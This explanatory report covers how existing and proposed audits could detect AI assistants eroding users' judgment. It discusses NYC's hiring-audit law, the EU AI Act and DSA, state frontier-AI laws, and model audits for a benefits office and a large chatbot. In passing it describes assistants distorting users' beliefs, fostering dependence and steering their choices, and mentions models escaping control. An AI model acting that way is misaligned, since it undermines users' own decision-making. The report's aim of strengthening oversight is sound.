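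The Stanford group found that more than half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. This suggests that audits should not treat assistants as tools for trivial errands. The user set the direction in nearly three-quarters of the conversations, but that is only partly reassuring, because a user can appear to direct the work while adopting the AI's preferences, as most of the analysts did in the coin-flip trial.

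The pilot could not follow anyone over time, because each study drew its own random sample. It included no experiments on users, and it excluded business customers, so it probably missed most decisions like the hiring manager's. METR's sample spanned the release of a new model, which allows a before-and-after comparison, but everyone in it was already using AI.

Secrecy also makes mistakes hard to find, because a badly worded question can put conversations in the wrong category and nobody can read them to check. The groups therefore tried out their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Its users are more casual than Claude's, and some questions that worked on WildChat gave misleading results on the Claude conversations. Anthropic withheld the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording had misled the model.

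Privacy protection makes rare harms harder to find. Anthropic drops or merges any cluster with too few users, so that nobody can work out who is in it. At the rate Sharma and colleagues found, a sample of 250,000 conversations would contain about 190 cases of severe potential for distorted beliefs. If these fell into ten patterns, each would have about 19 cases on average, and the rarer patterns could disappear from the results.

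Anthropic also hired specialists at Imperial College London to attack the data. In two weeks they failed to identify any user, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source program. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially. Following the same people for months would add to the risk, since each additional conversation narrows down who someone could be. The company says it would have to reconsider its privacy rules before allowing such tracking.

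Auditors could avoid some of these obstacles by recruiting people who agree to share their conversations. They could give participants different versions of an open model, as Kirk and colleagues did for a month, and test each person before, during and long after use. About half of American adults were not using chatbots in early 2026, so auditors could still measure some people before they start, though these people may differ from early adopters.

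If 2,000 volunteers each had five conversations a week for six months, that would make 260,000. At the rate in the Claude data, about 200 would show severe potential for distorted beliefs, and with the volunteers' permission, researchers could read every one. They might find fewer than 200, because people in crisis, who seem to be most at risk, are probably among the least likely to sign up.

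## Do existing audits match the stakes?

A study of volunteers could show that an assistant was weakening people's judgment, but nobody would have to act on the finding. An audit can have more force because a law can require a company or public office to undergo one and fix the problems it finds. An audit is a structured examination of a system against stated criteria by someone able to report failure. Several laws now require audits or human oversight of AI. Lawmakers mostly had discrimination, illegal content or catastrophes in mind, though some of the laws could still catch a gradual loss of agency.

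### Matching an audit to the stakes

An audit matches the stakes if its scope, depth, frequency, independence and power to force changes increase with the number of people affected, the importance of the decisions and the difficulty of reversing them. Food inspectors work roughly this way. A stall at a village fête may get a brief check, while a kitchen that feeds 800 schoolchildren gets regular visits from an inspector who can close it.

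A rule for choosing which systems to audit could miss serious harm if it considered only the number of users or only the typical use. Counting only users would exclude a benefits office that decides 40,000 claims a year, even though a wrong refusal can leave a family unable to pay the rent. An assistant with a billion users could be missed because severe problems are rare in typical use. At the rate of severe potential for distorted beliefs that Sharma and colleagues found (0.076%), it would still produce about 760,000 such conversations a week if each user had one conversation weekly.

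How often to audit depends mostly on how hard the loss is to reverse. A hospital that needs four years to train someone to read scans without AI can still act if a yearly audit shows that its staff are losing the skill. If it audits only every six years, there may be too few people left to do the training.

### New York City's hiring audits

The law closest to the hiring manager's case is New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which covers software used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring and promotion. The city has enforced it since July 2023. Employers that use such software must have an independent bias audit less than a year old, publish a summary of the results, and notify applicants. Fines run up to $1,500 per violation per day.

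The audit compares groups of applicants. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and the software advances 50 men and 40 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. US enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and it requires no specific action whatever the audit finds, according to the city's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023). Other laws against discrimination still apply.

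Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for these audits and found 116 published by early November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies used applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report. That comparison exaggerates the problem, because the law doesn't cover some of this software and some of the companies may not use it to hire in New York. But employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law. *Null Compliance* (2024) is named after this situation.

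Missing data can make existing audits look better than they should. If the software in the example also rejected 20 women who hadn't stated their sex, the women's true selection rate would be 40 out of 120, and their impact ratio would be 0.67 instead of 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found no ratio below the 0.8 line in most of the audits they examined, but they calculate that missing data could often be hiding one.

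Enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law has been weak. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, describes a review by the New York State Comptroller. The city department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same 32. When the staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

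Even perfect enforcement would do little for the hiring manager's agency. *The Rules of the City of New York* covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The manager probably meets that test, since she accepted the ranking unchanged. A colleague who said she gave equal weight to the ranking and her own reading would be exempt, even if she had never disagreed with the software.

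The law also applies only when software assesses people who have already applied. Auditors would not look at the job advertisement, where "five years of experience" came from, and their ratios would leave out anyone the advertisement discouraged from applying.

### The EU's human-oversight duty

The EU's AI Act addresses automation bias by name. Its *Article 14* requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override it, stop it, and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on its output automatically. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, which is close to requiring that oversight match the stakes.

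The word "aware" makes the requirement weak. The accountant who pays a duplicate invoice because the software didn't flag it may already know about automation bias. A supplier could point to a training slide on the subject without anyone measuring how many errors the overseers catch. A regulator might reply that "effectively" requires more than a slide, which seems right, but enforcing that reading requires a test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) cites effective human oversight as a key example of a requirement that traditional compliance testing can't easily address. For most high-risk uses, suppliers also assess their own compliance, without an outside auditor.

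The duty doesn't apply yet. An amendment to the Act, described in National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed it until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for employment, education and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. One reason for the delay, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, was to have technical standards ready before the duties begin. The people writing those standards could still require evidence that overseers catch errors, which would make the duty the strongest existing protection against careless approval. Compliance will be mostly paperwork if they accept documents and warnings instead.

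Article 14 already goes further for systems that identify people remotely by face or another physical trait. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. No such rule applies when an AI recommends refusing someone's claim for benefits.

### Do platform audits reach ChatGPT?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" they create, and to pay for a yearly independent audit. The auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative, according to Prighter's online copy of *Article 37*. A company that gets anything less than a positive opinion has a month to adopt a plan, and must justify any recommendation it doesn't follow. Fines for breaking the DSA can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, according to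 EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU*.

ChatGPT came under these rules through its search function, which had 159.1 million users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that these are only some of ChatGPT's European users, and that it isn't settled whether the rules also cover ordinary chat. They think chat might count as one of the "related systems" whose risks OpenAI must assess along with those of its service. If it doesn't, the audit could examine how ChatGPT picks sources for a question about mortgage rates, but not a conversation in which it advises a woman to leave her husband.

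The duties start around the start of 2027. Under the EU's audit rules, published on EUR-Lex, the first audited period begins four months after the company receives notice, and the report is due within a year of that date. If OpenAI received notice on the day of the announcement, 31 August 2026, its first report would be due around the end of 2027.

Loss of agency isn't on the DSA's list of risks. The nearest entries in Prighter's *Article 34* are consumer protection and serious negative consequences for physical and mental well-being. A company could reasonably classify emotional dependence under the second, but the case of a contented user who has stopped making up her own mind would be harder to classify.

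Experience with social media suggests that companies won't extend the list on their own. The DSA requires them to consider how their algorithms contribute to each risk, but Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) found that many early assessments concentrated on what users post. Facebook's and Instagram's covered mental well-being but included little serious analysis of whether the products' features encouraged problematic use. The European Board for Digital Services is supposed to identify the most important risks each year, but *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) calls the board's first report largely a descriptive compilation.

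The DSA's data-access rules may be more useful than its audits. Approved researchers can request data from designated services to study systemic risks, and AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. Researchers could ask OpenAI for data on how people use ChatGPT's answers over time, if they could tie the request to one of the systemic risks listed in the DSA.

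### Audits for catastrophes

Three US states regulate the developers of the most powerful models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Only Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a possible shift in regulation from disclosure to outside verification.

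The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has some good provisions. It requires audits from 2028 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Developers face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Violations include a developer's failure to follow its own framework.

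However, the framework covers only catastrophic risk, which is narrowly defined. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It must come from a single incident in which a model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful oversight, or escapes control. If ten million people gradually stopped making their own decisions, that would meet none of these conditions. A developer could add effects on users to its framework, but it can be fined for breaking its promises, so it has a reason not to promise more than the law requires.

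The table compares the laws as they stand in December 2026.

| Law | Status | What it examines | Outside audit | After a bad result | Could it detect slow loss of agency? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | In force | Selection rates by sex and race | Yearly | No action required under this law | No |
| EU AI Act, human oversight | Applies from December 2027 | Whether people can oversee high-risk systems | Usually none | Regulators can order changes and impose fines | Yes, if standards require tests of the overseers |
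| EU Digital Services Act | Applies to ChatGPT from about January 2027 | Systemic risks, including to well-being | Yearly | Follow the recommendations or justify not doing so | Partly, if it covers chat and dependence |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from January 2028 | The developer's framework for catastrophic risk | Yearly | Fines for violations | No |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | California in force, New York from January 2027 | Published frameworks and incident reports | None | Fines for violations | No |

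### More certainty about the same claims

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, is the most developed proposal for auditing frontier AI developers. It calls for outside experts to check developers' safety and security claims using confidential information, and it defines four AI Assurance Levels to show how far a reader can rely on the result. The levels range from an audit of particular systems over a limited time, at the first, to continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor, at the fourth. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

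The DSA similarly requires auditors to reach a "reasonable level of assurance". According to a passage reproduced by Lexaris, this means high but not absolute confidence that no misstatement has gone undetected.

A higher audit level makes a claim more certain but doesn't make it more relevant. An audit at the highest level could establish beyond doubt that a developer follows its plan for preventing bioweapons without showing whether users had stopped thinking for themselves. One of Brundage and colleagues' four risk areas is social harm that emerges from use, such as addiction to AI. That would cover the people in Kirk and colleagues' trial who wanted the AI more while liking it less. It would probably miss the analysts who adopted an agent's choice of measure, because their behaviour didn't look like an addiction or an injury.

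### An audit for a benefits office

Suppose an office decides 10,000 claims for support a quarter. An AI recommends granting or refusing each one, and a caseworker approves or overrules the recommendation. If the AI wrongly recommends refusal in 2% of claims, and caseworkers catch 90% of these mistakes, 20 people a quarter wrongly go without support. If they catch 40%, 120 people do.

In New York City, nobody has to measure this. The city publishes a yearly list of its agencies' algorithmic tools, but relies on the agencies to report them, according to City & State New York (2026). Local Law 144 covers hiring and promotion, not benefits. In the EU, systems that public authorities use to judge eligibility for essential benefits count as high-risk, so the human-oversight duty will apply to them from December 2027.

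An audit that matched the stakes could look like this. The thresholds are proposals, and a real office would need to adjust them.

| What the auditor examines | How often | What result requires action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How many of 100 planted wrong recommendations caseworkers catch | Every quarter, and after any major change to the AI | Fewer than 75 |
| Whether 200 real refusals hold up when a second caseworker decides them without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first decision | Every quarter | A supervisor reverses more than 10 |
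| Whether staff can decide a day's claims accurately without the AI | Every year | They make clearly more errors than at the last test, or can't finish urgent claims on time |

The pass mark of 75 allows for luck. An office whose staff catch 80% of errors on average would fail about 9% of the time, while one whose staff catch only 65% would pass about 2% of the time. The second caseworker covers judgment calls, such as whether a claimant had a "good reason" for missing an appointment. Two caseworkers would sometimes disagree even without AI, so the auditor should first measure how often.

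If the office failed the first test, it would have to hide the AI's recommendation from caseworkers until they had recorded a decision. This rule would stay in place until the office passed again. The office would also have to re-examine the refusals made since its last pass, so that the audit helped claimants already harmed as well as future ones. If it failed the yearly test, the office could not cut staff or give the AI more types of claim until it had trained enough people.

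The auditor should report to someone outside the office who can enforce all this, such as a state comptroller. Claimants can't go elsewhere as customers can, so they depend more on outside enforcement.

### An audit for an assistant with a billion users

An audit of the assistant should concentrate on conversations about health, money, relationships, work and politics, and on effects too small to notice in any one person. It can skip trivial questions.

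| What the auditor examines | How often | What result requires action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rate of severe potential for distorted beliefs, old version against new | With every major release | A rise of a quarter or more |
| Whether the order in which the assistant presents sound options changes what people choose | Twice a year | The first option gains more than 10 percentage points |
| Whether volunteers stand by their decisions and can still reason through new ones without the assistant, compared with people who use it little or not at all | Every six months, with the same people for at least two years | A clear decline relative to the comparison group |
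| Whether users can move their history to a rival and turn off presets | Every year | An ordinary user can't do it in an hour |

A widely used assistant would quickly produce enough conversations for the first test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.076% to 0.095%, the auditor would need about 370,000 conversations from each version. An assistant with a billion conversations a week has that many in about four minutes. People would still have to read a sample of the conversations that a classifier flagged, with the users' permission.

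The consequences should differ too. A jump in severe cases after a release is easy to undo, so the developer should have to restore the old version or fix the new one within days. A slow decline among volunteers is harder to interpret, because the heaviest users may already differ from everyone else. It should trigger a randomized trial of a changed design within six months, and the developer should have to adopt the change if people do better with it. Waiting for certainty would be a mistake, because a billion people could spend years using the old design in the meantime.

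In the second test, the auditor should count only decisions the user has described as important, since it hardly matters if the order determines which of two good restaurants the user picks.

No existing law requires such an audit, but the DSA comes closest. The European Commission could tell OpenAI that it expects the company's risk assessment to cover dependence and undue influence, and the yearly auditor could then check whether it does. Illinois law already has the access rules and fines, but lawmakers would have to broaden it to cover these risks.

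### Would these audits do any good?

There is no agreed way to score agency. The people who checked HumanAgencyBench's scoring disagreed considerably with one another, and a developer could fairly object to fines based on a contested number. This is a strong argument against a single agency score and against heavy penalties based on the assistant's longer-term results. It applies much less to the benefits office, where there is a clear answer to whether a caseworker noticed that a claimant's income was ten times too high. Regulators could start with the tests that have clear answers and require only publication for the rest until researchers have repeated the results.

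Auditors may not be independent, because the company they audit usually pays them. The DSA bars fees that depend on the result, limits an auditor to 10 consecutive years with the same company, and forbids it to sell the company related services for a year before and after the audit. Illinois also bans result-dependent fees, as well as any financial interest between auditor and company. These rules remove the crudest incentives to be lenient, but an auditor who hopes to be rehired still has one. A regulator could instead choose the auditor and bill the company. Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering its law, so adding a levy to pay for audits would be a small step. New York's experience suggests that it matters who does the checking, since the Comptroller found far more potential problems than the responsible department did.

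Privacy is a bigger obstacle to auditing the assistant than to auditing the benefits office. The office's auditor reads files the office already holds, under existing confidentiality rules, while the assistant's auditor would want to follow people through months of conversations about their marriages and illnesses. Relying on tallies and volunteers instead would miss some harms, but that seems acceptable because an audit that exposed people's confidences would also do harm.

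In an office that handles many claims, the audit takes little staff time compared with what the AI saves. Suppose the AI cuts the time per claim from 30 minutes to 10, saving the office about 3,300 hours a quarter. Caseworkers would spend about 17 hours on the planted errors and about 100 on the 200 second decisions. Together that is 3.5% of the time saved, not counting the auditor's fee. The same audit would be impractical for a village office with 400 claims a quarter, where 100 planted errors would swamp the real work. Small offices that use the same software could pool their samples, though a pooled result might hide one office where nobody checks anything.

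The most serious objection may be that a weak audit is worse than none. Gerchick and colleagues report that after Local Law 144 took effect, one news outlet described it as making companies prove that their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist". The law requires no such proof. Human oversight can also give false reassurance. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economic researcher Johannes Walter complains that too many people see it as a panacea and stop worrying once a person is looking over the output. A certificate could also make caseworkers more complacent, because hearing that a system has passed its audit gives them one more reason not to check it.

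The best protection is to publish the audit result instead of a seal of approval. A claimant can't act on "Approved for responsible use", but if she reads that caseworkers caught only 62 of 100 wrong recommendations last quarter, she has a good reason to appeal.
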